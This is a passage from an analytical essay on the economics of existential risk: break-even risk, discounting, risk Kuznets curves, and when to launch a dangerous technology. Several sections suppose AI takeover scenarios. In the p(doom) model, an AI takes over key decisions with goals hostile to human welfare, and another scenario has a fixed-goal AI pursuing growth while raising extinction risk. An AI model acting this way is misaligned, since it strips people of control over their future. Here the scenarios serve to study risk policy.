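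Progress might also lengthen the future by helping people defend against natural disasters. Forethought's essay accepts this possibility but points out that the natural risk of extinction is already very low, while progress seems to have created larger dangers. It might be better to speed up only some kinds of progress, such as moral and institutional progress, and perhaps to delay some technologies. Advocates of growth may not welcome this, because if progress in general were harmful but some parts of it were beneficial, the remaining parts would be worse than the average. None of this shows that people would be better off without progress, since a civilisation that will one day destroy itself may still have a much better future than one that never develops.

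### How good a surviving future would be

Civilisation could survive and still fall far short of what was possible. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this problem in a series of essays. The first, *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), contrasts efforts to avoid futures of roughly zero value with efforts to make good futures better.

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as

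S × F

S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if that loss does not happen. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) sets S at 80% and F at 10% of the best feasible future, for illustration. The expected value of the future is their product, 8% of the best feasible. Making survival certain would raise it only to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

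In this model, the break-even risk depends only on the proportion by which a transition raises F. The break-even risk is the same whether the future lasts a thousand years or a billion, because F measures the quality of the whole future. Faster growth in consumption may raise F only a little. If people will be rich on either path, F depends more on what they do with their wealth, how they share it and which values guide them. A rushed transition that made bad values permanent could lower F, and a society should then refuse it even if there were no risk of extinction.

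The 10% figure is illustrative, and people will disagree about it because they disagree about what makes a future good. Cowen, for example, doubts that technology could make human life a hundred times better. He told Wiblin in the interview published by Conversations with Tyler that it might become "twice as good and quite a bit longer". If he is right about how much each life can improve, most further improvement would have to come from more people or a longer future.

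*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a related model in the series that multiplies several factors, each between zero and one. It argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth only 10^-20 of the best, so improving the future would matter astronomically more than surviving. It also objects that a product of positive factors can never be negative, although civilisation could easily produce a future worse than none.

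In S × F, F is an average, so it can include bad futures as negative values. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth −50, so F is 85. A transition that raised the chance of the bad future to 20% would lower F to 70. That does as much harm as an extinction risk of about 18%, but an assessment of extinction risk alone would not include it.

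### If civilisation will not last long anyway

Both Bostrom's exchange rate and the tiny risk that D/T allows depend on a future of billions of years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who believe existential risk is high are not justified in assuming such a long future. *Summary* (Harris, 2023), a digest of Thorstad's paper, describes a model in which the risk is the same in every century.

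Suppose that each century is worth v if civilisation survives it, and that the risk per century is h. The expected value of the future is

(1 − h)v + (1 − h)²v + (1 − h)³v + … = v(1 − h)/h

If h is 20%, the future is worth only 4v. Halving the risk for the present century alone raises this to 4.5v, and removing that risk raises it to 5v. However dangerous the present century is, making it perfectly safe is worth no more than one century of civilisation. If h is 2%, the future is worth 49v, but halving this century's risk still adds only 0.5v, because the smaller reduction in risk offsets the larger value of the future.

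A society with a short expected future has less to lose from a gamble. In Thorstad's model, if a transition would double the value of the next century and change nothing after that, its break-even risk is h/(1 + h), where h is the risk of extinction in each century.

| Existing risk per century | Expected value of the future | Break-even risk for doubling the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 17% |
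| 2% | 49v | 2% |
| 0.1% | 999v | 0.1% |

The extra risk worth taking for one much better century nearly equals the risk civilisation already faces each century. If that existing risk is 20%, avoiding one percentage point of extra risk is worth a delay of four or five years, rather than Bostrom's 10 million.

The result would change if each century were better than the one before, since more of the total value would then lie in the future. But a high risk makes those better centuries less likely. Harris reports that, with risks of around 20%, a 10% reduction in total risk would be worth between half and four and a half times as much as the present century. A permanent reduction would do more, since halving the risk in every century raises the value of the future from 4v to 9v. A transition that achieved this would justify accepting up to about a 56% chance of immediate catastrophe. Something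 like Bostrom's conclusion would hold only if the risk fell very low and stayed there, which Thorstad considers unlikely.

Wei Dai, commenting on Harris's summary, asks what could keep the risk at 10% per century forever. Once a civilisation has discovered every important technology, it could build defences against all the known dangers and would face no new ones. The risk would remain high only if there were no affordable defence against some threat, and he puts the chance of that at perhaps 20%.

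Even a little doubt of this kind makes a large difference to Thorstad's argument. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk will stay at 20% per century, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is only 0.01%, now and in every later century. The expected value of the future is then about 1,000v, nearly all of it from the less likely case, and the break-even risk for doubling the next century's value falls from 17% to less than 0.1%. To justify a large gamble, a pessimist would have to be almost certain that civilisation will be short-lived, or refuse to let a small chance of an enormous future decide the matter.

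In *Tyler Cowen*, a 2020 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen explained that his argument for growth needs a time horizon that is neither too short nor too long, because over a very long one only safety matters. He had once guessed, half in jest, that civilisation had another 700 or 800 years left. He reasoned that a major war is unlikely in any one year but will happen over enough years, and that weapons of mass destruction are likely to get cheaper.

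Patel suggested that standing still might not be the cautious choice, since growth may be the only way to solve the problems a civilisation is bound to meet. Cowen agreed, and added that someone who expected humans to settle the galaxy could accept a very long horizon without becoming obsessed with safety, because the gains from settlement would be so large. He does not expect such settlement, given the distances and the speed of light. He also dislikes the implication that everything on Earth would hardly matter beside a small chance of settling space, which he compares to Pascal's wager. He thinks growth on Earth must be finite but could continue for a long time, and that conflict is more likely to limit it than energy or living space.

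His case also fails if the horizon is too short. He told Wiblin that if civilisation may well end quite soon, maximising growth is no longer the right goal, and people have to fall back on moral rules. In the same interview, as recorded by Conversations with Tyler, he put the chance of a collapse within a thousand years at "at least" 10%. At a constant risk, exactly 10% would mean an expected future of about 9,500 years. An expected future of 800 years would mean a 71% chance of collapse within a thousand, so his two statements are consistent only because he said "at least". By collapse he meant a return to poverty and roving violent bands, not the death of every human, so his estimates overstate the risk of extinction.

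Some gambles would look much better over Cowen's 800-year horizon. Reaching a plateau a century sooner would justify a risk of up to 12.5%, compared with 0.01% if the future lasted a million years. The break-even risk still depends heavily on the utility function. Over 800 years with no discounting, raising growth from 2% to 10% has a break-even risk of 70% with logarithmic utility and 0.7% if γ is 2. The 70% figure also assumes that incomes multiply by more than 10^33, and growth would probably reach physical limits well before the 800 years ended.

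### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Thorstad's constant risk works like a discount rate, and *The Paradox of Doom* (by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner) compares its effect with that of individual deaths. Let M be the yearly risk of extinction and m the yearly chance that one person dies. Either would end a selfish person's life, so he treats them alike and discounts the future by about M + m. For a family or society with a constant population, births make up for individual deaths, so the discount rate is only M.

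Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene", the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that natural selection favours genes that improve their own chances of being copied. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so one birth makes up for only part of one death. The table is based on an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a death rate of 1% and a constant population.

| Point of view | Yearly discount rate |
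|---|---|
| A selfish person | about 1.1% |
| A line of genes | about 0.6% |
| A family or a whole society | 0.1% |

The rates that matter here are the ones people believe in, since nobody has observed how often human extinction happens. If a society came to believe that the yearly risk was 1% rather than 0.1%, the weight it gave to welfare a century away would fall from 90% to 37%. It would have less reason to make any investment that pays off slowly, and Growiec and Prettner argue that this includes investment in preventing extinction. Their paradox is that people who take the danger seriously become more impatient, so they do less about it, and the danger grows. Growiec and Prettner suggest this may help explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

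They allow one exception. People who believe that a particular measure will reduce the risk can both support it and lower their estimate of M. The exception is broad, because such measures are meant to reduce the risk. What remains of the paradox is close to Thorstad's result. With constant welfare and no other discounting, a yearly risk of 0.1% gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and cutting that risk by a tenth, or 0.01 percentage points, adds 111 years. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected future is 100 years, and the same 0.01-point cut adds only one year.

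Wiblin suggested to Cowen that a more dangerous world may also offer easier ways to reduce the danger, and Cowen agreed. Halving the 1% risk would add 100 years, nearly as much as the small cut adds in the safer world. So a high risk weakens the case for small safety improvements much more than it weakens the case for large ones.

The effect of background extinction risk on a society's willingness to gamble also depends on the curvature of utility. Suppose a society discounts only for extinction and comes to believe that this risk is 1% a year instead of 0.1%. With logarithmic utility, the break-even risk for 10% growth falls from 75% to 50%. With γ = 2, it rises from 0.5% to 3.5%. A society with γ = 2 might therefore reject a transition with a 2% risk while it believes the yearly background risk is 0.1%, but accept it after becoming convinced that some unrelated danger would probably destroy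 it within a century or two.

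## Why standing still can also be dangerous

Thorstad's model keeps the risk of extinction the same in every century, however fast people get richer. If growth could reduce that risk, a society that stood still would give up that reduction as well as income, and V0 in the break-even rule would be lower than it looks. Aschenbrenner made this argument in a solo 2020 draft, and he and Trammell later rebuilt the model together. The derivations below follow their December 2024 text. In their December 2025 abstract, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

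The danger of standing still comes almost entirely from people's own inventions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) used the record of large natural catastrophes and the typical survival of other mammal species to estimate a rate of less than one natural extinction in 870,000 years. A world facing only natural dangers could expect to stand still for hundreds of thousands of years. Nobody has measured today's human-made hazard, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1% a year, to match a figure often cited from Stern (2007). That is at least 870 times the natural rate.

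### Time spent at each level of technology

Suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Some knowledge raises it, such as how to engineer a virus, and some lowers it, such as how to detect a new disease early. Cumulative risk, X, is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time the world spends there, added up over all levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here δ(A) is the yearly hazard at level A, and Ȧ is how far technology advances in a year, so 1/Ȧ is the number of years each step takes. If the world spends 100 years at levels where the hazard is 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk is 10%. If it advances twice as fast, it passes through the same levels in 50 years and the cumulative risk falls to 5%.

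Over an unlimited future, X is finite if the hazard falls fast enough at advanced levels, and any acceleration then lowers X. Otherwise, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain eventually. A temporary acceleration can't change that, but a permanent one sometimes can by making X finite. Standing still always makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the hazard stays at the same positive level forever.

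Acceleration can still look reckless to the people living through it. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year in the present stage of technology, 0.5% in the next stage and close to zero after that, and each of the first two stages lasts 50 years at the current speed. The table shows the cumulative risk on three paths.

| Path | After 50 years | After 150 years | Over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 5% | 15% | no limit |
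| Current speed | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Twice the current speed | 15% | 15% | 15% |

After 50 years, the fast society has run three times as much risk as the other two, although it will be the safest in the long run. For the first 150 years, standing still is safer than doubling the speed. In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the *short* term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. Many people who worry about extinction have assumed that concern for the distant future requires slowing down.

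Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of biotechnology again. If such shocks kept happening, one of these repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

Nothing so far gives a reason to think the hazard will ever fall. Writers such as Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Ord have suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a single dangerous period that will either end civilisation or give way to lasting safety. Thorstad objects that people mostly assert this with little defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree, and offer an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall, which is that safety is a luxury good, as in Jones's work.

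In their model, A is also the most that a society could consume. It actually consumes a share x of that, and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing goods. Consumption C and the hazard are then

C = A × x and δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall scale of the danger. Technology makes the world more dangerous if nobody responds, so α is above zero. But β is larger than α, so a society that puts all its new wealth into safety can bring the hazard down. Take α = 1 and β = 2, and let technology double. If people go on consuming everything, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level, x falls by half, and the hazard is 2 × ¼, or half what it was. If β were no larger than α, the hazard could fall only if people kept getting poorer, and survival would require consumption to fall towards zero.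 Trammell and Aschenbrenner count that as destroying civilisation by other means.

A planner who weighs consumption against survival gives up consumption until the last 1% costs as much as it gains. In utility, 1% of consumption is worth 1% of C^(1−γ). Giving it up lowers the hazard by about β percent, which is worth β percent of the hazard times v, the value of the future. So the planner aims for

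C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

If γ is 2, the left-hand side is 1/C, which halves whenever consumption doubles. Once people are rich, the value of the future is close to its ceiling, so the hazard has to halve as well. In a poor society, consumption matters so much, and the future is worth so little by comparison, that the planner spends nothing on safety and lets the hazard rise with technology. The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve economists have drawn for pollution.

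Survival also requires the hazard to fall *fast enough*, and that depends on γ:

- If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a constant percentage each year, so cumulative risk is finite.
- If γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, and the yearly risks still add up without limit.
- If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

So growth leads to lasting safety only if utility has a ceiling. At the low values of γ that make huge gains in consumption look worth a large gamble, a rich society never spends enough on safety to survive. When γ is below 1, faster growth can even shorten civilisation's life. A society that stopped growing at a hazard of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that grew quickly to a level with a permanent hazard of 1% a year would last about 100.

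Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the curve with γ = 1.5, technology growing at 2% a year and a 2% discount rate. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks at nearly 0.2% about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving from today onwards is roughly 65%, even though the planner always chooses the best policy.

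By the paper's formulas, safety measures in this simulation hold long-run consumption growth to 0.8% a year, although technology would allow 2%, and the hazard falls by just 0.4% a year. Long-run survival also requires growth to stay fast. If technology grew only as the fourth power of time, it would never stop growing, but its growth rate would fall from 4% in the hundredth year to 0.4% in the thousandth, and the chance of long-run survival would be zero.

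Jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips just ten years of a danger that lasts for centuries. Halving the hazard at every date would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 81%.

In the model, people who expect faster growth later have a more valuable future to protect, so they buy more safety now, which strengthens the case for acceleration. The planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, which is unrealistic, and the hazard falls from then on. Ord put spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about $100 million in 2020, excluding consumption lost to regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a small change to the hazard formula would let safety spending begin while the hazard was still rising, without affecting the long run.

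### When inventing is the dangerous part

The argument so far is about state risk, but transition risk need not fall when progress speeds up. Ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe have a cumulative risk of about 10%, whether they take a year or a century. Jones's "Russian roulette" model has this property, and the only way to avoid the danger is never to carry out the experiments.

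The risk of an experiment may also depend on how many others are under way. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress. Each step of progress takes time proportional to 1/Ȧ, so the risk per step is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, the risk per step doesn't depend on speed. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk of every step, perhaps because researchers have less time to learn from one result before they try something else.

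Most societies would face both kinds of risk at once. Suppose the state hazard is 0.1% a year and technology has a century of progress left at today's speed. Suppose also that the transition hazard is 0.025% a year at today's speed and rises with the square of the speed.

| Speed | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 20% | 1.25% | 21.25% |
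| Today's | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Twice today's | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Four times today's | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

The safest speed here is twice today's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that a hazard of this kind can make the risk-minimising growth rate finite, but that it "remains positive" as long as there is any state risk (December 2025 text, quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). Below that rate, according to their abstract, faster technology brings more consumption and less cumulative risk, so only growth above it involves a trade-off between the two.

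The safest speed can be positive and still slower than today's. In the example, it would be half of today's if the transition hazard were 0.4% a year at today's speed. The general result rules out a permanent halt, but whether the world should speed up or slow down depends on the sizes of the two hazards, which nobody knows.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also let a planner respond to transition risk. Once a society is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative transition risk for standard values of γ (2 or less), even in many cases where ζ is above 1. This is partly because one safety measure can cover several experiments. Suppose halving the risk from experiments costs half of consumption. People must make that sacrifice twice if two experiments happen one after the other, but only once if they happen together. This assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater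 for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. They describe this part of their model as "in no sense a thorough study".

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same distinction to AI companies. Slowing down spreads the same capability gain over more months, which adds state risk from the models already in use and leaves the transition risk unchanged. A pause stops the transition risk while it lasts, but the state risk continues because people keep using existing models.

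### When technology outruns safety

Speeding up "technology" lowers state risk only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A × x, and x now falls as 1/(1 + t)² because protective policies and tools improve with time alone. These protections arrive on the same dates however fast technology advances.

If the hazard starts at 1% a year and technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk over all time is 2%, so civilisation has a 98% chance of surviving. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, from the same starting hazard, the hazard still falls every year, but too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe. The chance of survival is 54% after 1,000 years and 14% after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

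Some protections may need time of their own, since treaties take years to negotiate and a new agency has to learn its job. Gan models an AI laboratory whose safety research builds up a stock of knowledge. In a scenario based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, developing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the laboratory first works only on safety and then follows the same path of development, the risk is 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. The 75% is the forecasters' assumption, so the scenario shows how much the order of work could matter but provides little evidence about the actual danger.

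The order in which inventions arrive can matter more than the overall speed. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and a complete defence against it in 30, with a risk of 1% a year in between.

| What changes | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | year 20 | year 30 | 10% |
| Everything twice as fast | year 10 | year 15 | 5% |
| Everything half as fast | year 40 | year 60 | 20% |
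| Only the danger twice as fast | year 10 | year 30 | 20% |
| Only the defence twice as fast | year 20 | year 15 | 0% |

Speeding up everything is better than slowing everything down, consistent with the general argument. Speeding up only the defence is better still, and delaying only the danger by ten years would work equally well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that selective measures, such as supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens, may do more than speeding up or slowing down everything. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* calls such a policy differential technological development, and lists it as an alternative both to racing ahead and to shutting everything down.

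It is hard to tell the two kinds of technology apart early enough. Research on how viruses spread may help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the objection that invention and development are "hardly separable" from the scientific inquiry they depend on. This objection applies more to steering basic science than to steering its applications, because a government can fund a vaccine factory without funding a pathogen laboratory.

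### Who chooses the policy

The 2020 draft was structured differently from the later versions. In its model, inventors could choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and the hazard rose with consumption and fell with the quantity of safety goods. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* summarises the draft as showing that faster growth made each year more dangerous but got people sooner to the point where they would spend heavily on safety. Aschenbrenner already allowed for an exception, which is that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy adds a great deal of danger and research runs quickly into diminishing returns.

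Thorstad criticised the model in that draft, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new version withstands his criticism. Their reply fills a gap in the case for a time of perils by giving a mechanism that can push the hazard towards zero. The mechanism may not work in practice, and a pessimist who expects a high risk in every century can still deny that governments will buy as much safety as the model requires.

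Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts also examined the 2020 draft, with input from Trammell, in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*. They find some common objections weak and some less common ones strong, and conclude that the paper should not change anyone's views very much. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, thinking of advanced AI, suspects that the argument fails if the peak of the curve is high enough. This is mistaken for pure state risk, since a higher peak makes it more urgent to get past. The objection is good if the peak consists of transition risk, which hurrying does not reduce. The commenter also suggests flattening the curve by spending more on safety while growth stays the same. In the simple model, halving the hazard at every level lowers cumulative risk as much as doubling the speed.

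A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), the post presenting Aschenbrenner's preliminary draft, quotes Carl Shulman's objection that the model has a single planner choosing safety policy for the good of the whole world. In reality, rival states and companies make these decisions, and each bears only part of the harm it might cause.

A small change to the December 2024 model shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten equal countries each choose their own x, contribute a tenth of the hazard, and care only about their own people. A country that gives up consumption to reduce the hazard then gets only a tenth of the benefit. With the simulation's values of β and γ, the long-run hazard at each level of technology is about six times as high as under a single planner. It still falls as technology advances, so there is still a Kuznets curve, but with a later and higher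 peak.

Outright rivalry could be worse than this, because a country or company may gain power by taking a risk before its rivals do. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms competing to build artificial general intelligence. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of doom. Growth alone does not provide consolidation, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor, which they find can each help in some circumstances.

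Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could reduce or even reverse their result, citing a 2024 paper by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that argues the world's response to existential risk is far from the best. They still maintain that slowing technology lowers cumulative state risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. In the ten-country example, the failure is lasting but not severe enough to stop the hazard from falling. An arms race in which each advance made restraint harder could be severe enough to do so.

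### Comparing against a safe alternative

Growiec and Prettner make nearly the opposite assumption about the slower path. The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the future of AI into four uncertain steps. Transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. After a takeover, its goals conflict with human welfare with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that it can't correct its goals when they later turn out to be harmful. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

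p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner choose values that roughly reproduce well-known people's estimates of the probability of doom, but stress that the separate probabilities are only illustrations. The last column below shows the chance of what they call "cornucopia", meaning very fast growth under an AI that keeps serving people.

| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
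| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |

The risk of doom is similar in all three rows, but the chance of cornucopia differs about tenfold. Someone who knows only p(doom) therefore can't say whether the gamble is worth taking.

If AI never takes over, Growiec and Prettner assume 1.75% growth and no existential risk at all. This is the kind of comparison to which Trammell and Aschenbrenner object. Growiec and Prettner answer in a footnote that a small constant background hazard would not change their results qualitatively, because they discount the future. The size of the correction is easy to work out when welfare is constant. If the background hazard is m and the discount rate is ρ, a technology that removed the hazard permanently would justify a transition risk of up to

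m/(ρ + m)

With a hazard of 0.1% a year, this is 2% at a discount rate of 5%, 4.8% at a rate of 2%, and 33% at a rate of 0.2%. Growiec and Prettner use discount rates across this range. Their footnote is fair at high rates, but for a patient society, the danger of standing still could justify a large gamble on its own, provided that success would remove that danger.

Growth could also have harmful side effects that nobody responds to. An AI with fixed goals might keep expanding the economy while pollution, new weapons or damage to people's minds made extinction more likely. Suppose the annual risk of extinction rises linearly with the logarithm of consumption, starting at zero and increasing by 0.1 percentage points each time consumption becomes 2.7 times as large. With 2% growth, humanity lasts about 280 years on average, and with 20% growth, about 89 years. Extinction is eventually certain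 in both cases, but faster growth brings it nearly two centuries earlier on average.

The formula behind this case is close to the one in the 2020 draft. Aschenbrenner's planner notices the danger and builds safety goods, while the AI with fixed goals does not. Whether the result is optimistic or pessimistic depends on whether anyone with the power to buy safety wants to do so.

### One dangerous technology

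Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky". The later models support this claim for growth in general, under fairly weak conditions. Faster growth makes long-run survival more likely if most of the danger is state risk and protective technologies and policies keep pace. Cheaper vaccines and better government fit those conditions well.

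A single hazardous technology is a different case, because its transition risk has to be weighed against the state risk it would remove. In the December 2024 simulation, a ten-year leap lowers cumulative risk by about 1.1 percentage points. A technology that brought progress forward by ten years would therefore lower the chance of survival if launching it carried a risk above about 1.1%. A technology that ended all later danger at once would improve the chance of survival even if launching it carried a risk of up to 35%. Advocates who appeal to the danger of stagnation need to say which effect they expect, because an end to all later danger is a far bolder prediction than a ten-year leap.

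A society can also refuse one technology without standing still. If it chose not to build a particular weapon, or a particular kind of AI, it could still improve its medicine, energy and institutions, and the hazard could fall as it did so. It would have to accept the remaining state risk for longer only if nothing else could provide the same protection as the technology it had refused.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies. In their model, one of the main ways growth lowers risk is by bringing about strict regulation sooner. A ban on a dangerous way of producing goods is one of the sacrifices that x represents, so growth is supposed to make a society more able to reject technologies that are profitable but dangerous.

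## Waiting, learning and lowering the risk first

A society can usually choose when to make a dangerous transition, and rarely has to decide once and for all whether to make it. A transition that would be reckless this year may be sensible in twenty years, either because engineers have made it safer or because researchers have learned how dangerous it really is.

A society that waits too long to launch loses some years of benefits and runs some extra state risk, but it can still decide to launch later, whereas one that launches too early and dies out cannot reverse its decision. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

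Suppose the slower path is worth 100, a successful transition is worth 200 and extinction is worth 0. There is a 20% chance that the technology would kill everyone, and otherwise it is harmless. Launching now is worth 80% of 200, or 160. If a few years of study would show whether the technology is deadly, the society could launch it if it is harmless and take the slower path if it isn't. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180, minus whatever is lost by delaying. Before that loss, the study adds 20 because it lets the society avoid launching a deadly technology, even though it doesn't make the technology safer.

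Studying a technology first can also justify pursuing one that would otherwise be rejected. If the technology has a 60% chance of being deadly, launching now is worth only 80, so a society that had to decide today would refuse. Waiting to learn whether it is deadly is worth 140. This information is most valuable when the risk is at the break-even level, here 50%, because an uninformed choice is then most likely to be wrong. Real studies are less reliable, and one that detected only half of all deadly technologies would add 10 rather than 20 in the first example.

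### The best date for a launch

Waiting can also lower the risk itself. Let h be the yearly state hazard, and suppose that it lasts until the transition and then ends. Let p be the transition risk, which safety work reduces at a rate s, so that p(t) = p₀e^(−st). The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

One more year of waiting lowers the transition risk by about s × p. It also adds a state risk of h, which costs h × (1 − p), because an earlier launch would have saved civilisation only if it had succeeded. The society should wait as long as the reduction is larger than the cost. The two are equal when s × p = h × (1 − p), which gives

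p* = h/(s + h)

Here p* is the transition risk at which the society should launch. Gan applies a similar comparison to AI laboratories and credits it to Damon Binder (2021) and Bostrom.

If the state hazard is 0.1% a year and safety work reduces the transition risk by 10% a year, the society should launch when that risk reaches about 1%. From a starting risk of 10%, this takes about 23 years. The chance of survival is then nearly 97%, compared with 90% for an immediate launch.

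| State hazard per year | Safety progress per year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 46 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 23 years |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% | 37 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 10 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 1 year |
| 0.1% | none | any level | none |

Slower safety progress can lengthen the wait because each reduction in risk takes longer. But if progress is very slow, the wait is shorter, because the reductions are no longer worth the state risk of waiting for them. Some of the danger may also be impossible to remove. If safety work could never bring the risk below 5%, the society in the second row should launch after 17 years, when the risk has fallen to about 5.9%.

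If there is no safety progress, the formula implies that an immediate launch is best at any risk short of certain extinction. This extreme result assumes that the state hazard would otherwise continue forever, that only this launch can end it, and that only survival matters. A society that could reduce the hazard by other means would have no reason to take such a gamble. But a delay that brings neither safety nor knowledge only adds state risk.

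The formula also gives different answers for different decision-makers. A government that fears nuclear attack might put the yearly chance of its own destruction at 1%, even if the hazard for humanity is 0.1%. It would be willing to launch at a 9% risk, while humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

### What the delay costs

So far the calculation has ignored the better lives that people could lead after the transition. Let r be the discount rate, and let G be the share of later welfare that people go without until then. If the transition doubles welfare, G is one half. With constant welfare before and after the transition, the launch point becomes

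p* = (h + rG)/(s + r + h)

The term rG is one year's forgone improvement as a share of the value of the whole future. The table uses a state hazard of 0.1%, safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 10%.

| Effect of the transition | Discount rate of 0.1% | Discount rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare rises from 6 to 7 | launch at 1.1%, after 22 years | launch at 3.2%, after 11 years |
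| Welfare doubles | launch at 1.5%, after 19 years | launch at 9.1%, after 1 year |

A large improvement can shorten the wait from decades to about a year, but only if people discount the future fairly heavily. If ordinary growth made people better off in the meantime, the improvement would be smaller and they would lose less by waiting.

When s is zero, this formula gives the break-even risk for a choice between now and never. If welfare doubles and the discount rate is 2%, that risk is 52%. With safety progress of 10% a year, the society should wait until the risk falls to 9.1%. A risk between 9.1% and 52% is worth taking if the only alternative is never to launch, but not if the society can launch later. The break-even risk is therefore an upper limit on what a society should accept, and it can be several times too high for one that can wait.

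Some of the growth lost through delay might have brought harm with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that transition costs may rise with the speed of change, as some economists think they did when Chinese imports disrupted labour markets. Laws and regulators may also fall behind, and political elites may use a temporary gain in power to take control of institutions. A slower transition would avoid some of this harm even if it did nothing to prevent extinction.

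### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Jones's stopping rule for a dangerous boom assumes that the economy doesn't grow without the new technology and that waiting doesn't make the technology safer. Houlden extends Jones's model by relaxing both assumptions.

Houlden first assumes the economy grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. This shortens the optimal boom from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the society should no longer start one at all. The change matters less if AI raises growth to 30% a year, because 2% growth is then a poor substitute.

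Houlden next considers a six-month pause before a boom with 30% growth. The pause reduces the yearly hazard from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It lowers welfare in most of the cases tried, because people wait longer for the boom. It raises welfare only if utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. The biggest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future. Societies whose utility has little curvature benefit more because they run the boom for longer, so a lower hazard protects them for more years.

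Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause when the hazard falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The original results included pauses of 5 years, which cut the hazard to 0.6%, and 13 years, which cut it to 0.27%. But in those results, not pausing was best unless the hazard fell quickly and either the curvature or the discount rate was low.

In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. The code had found local optima, which are better than nearby choices but not necessarily the best overall. Such a search can stop at a pause of zero because a short pause reduces welfare, even if a much longer one would increase it. With the corrected code, some of the best pauses are longer than zero. Houlden left the original table in place, but its zeros should no longer count as evidence against pausing.

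### Learning as time passes

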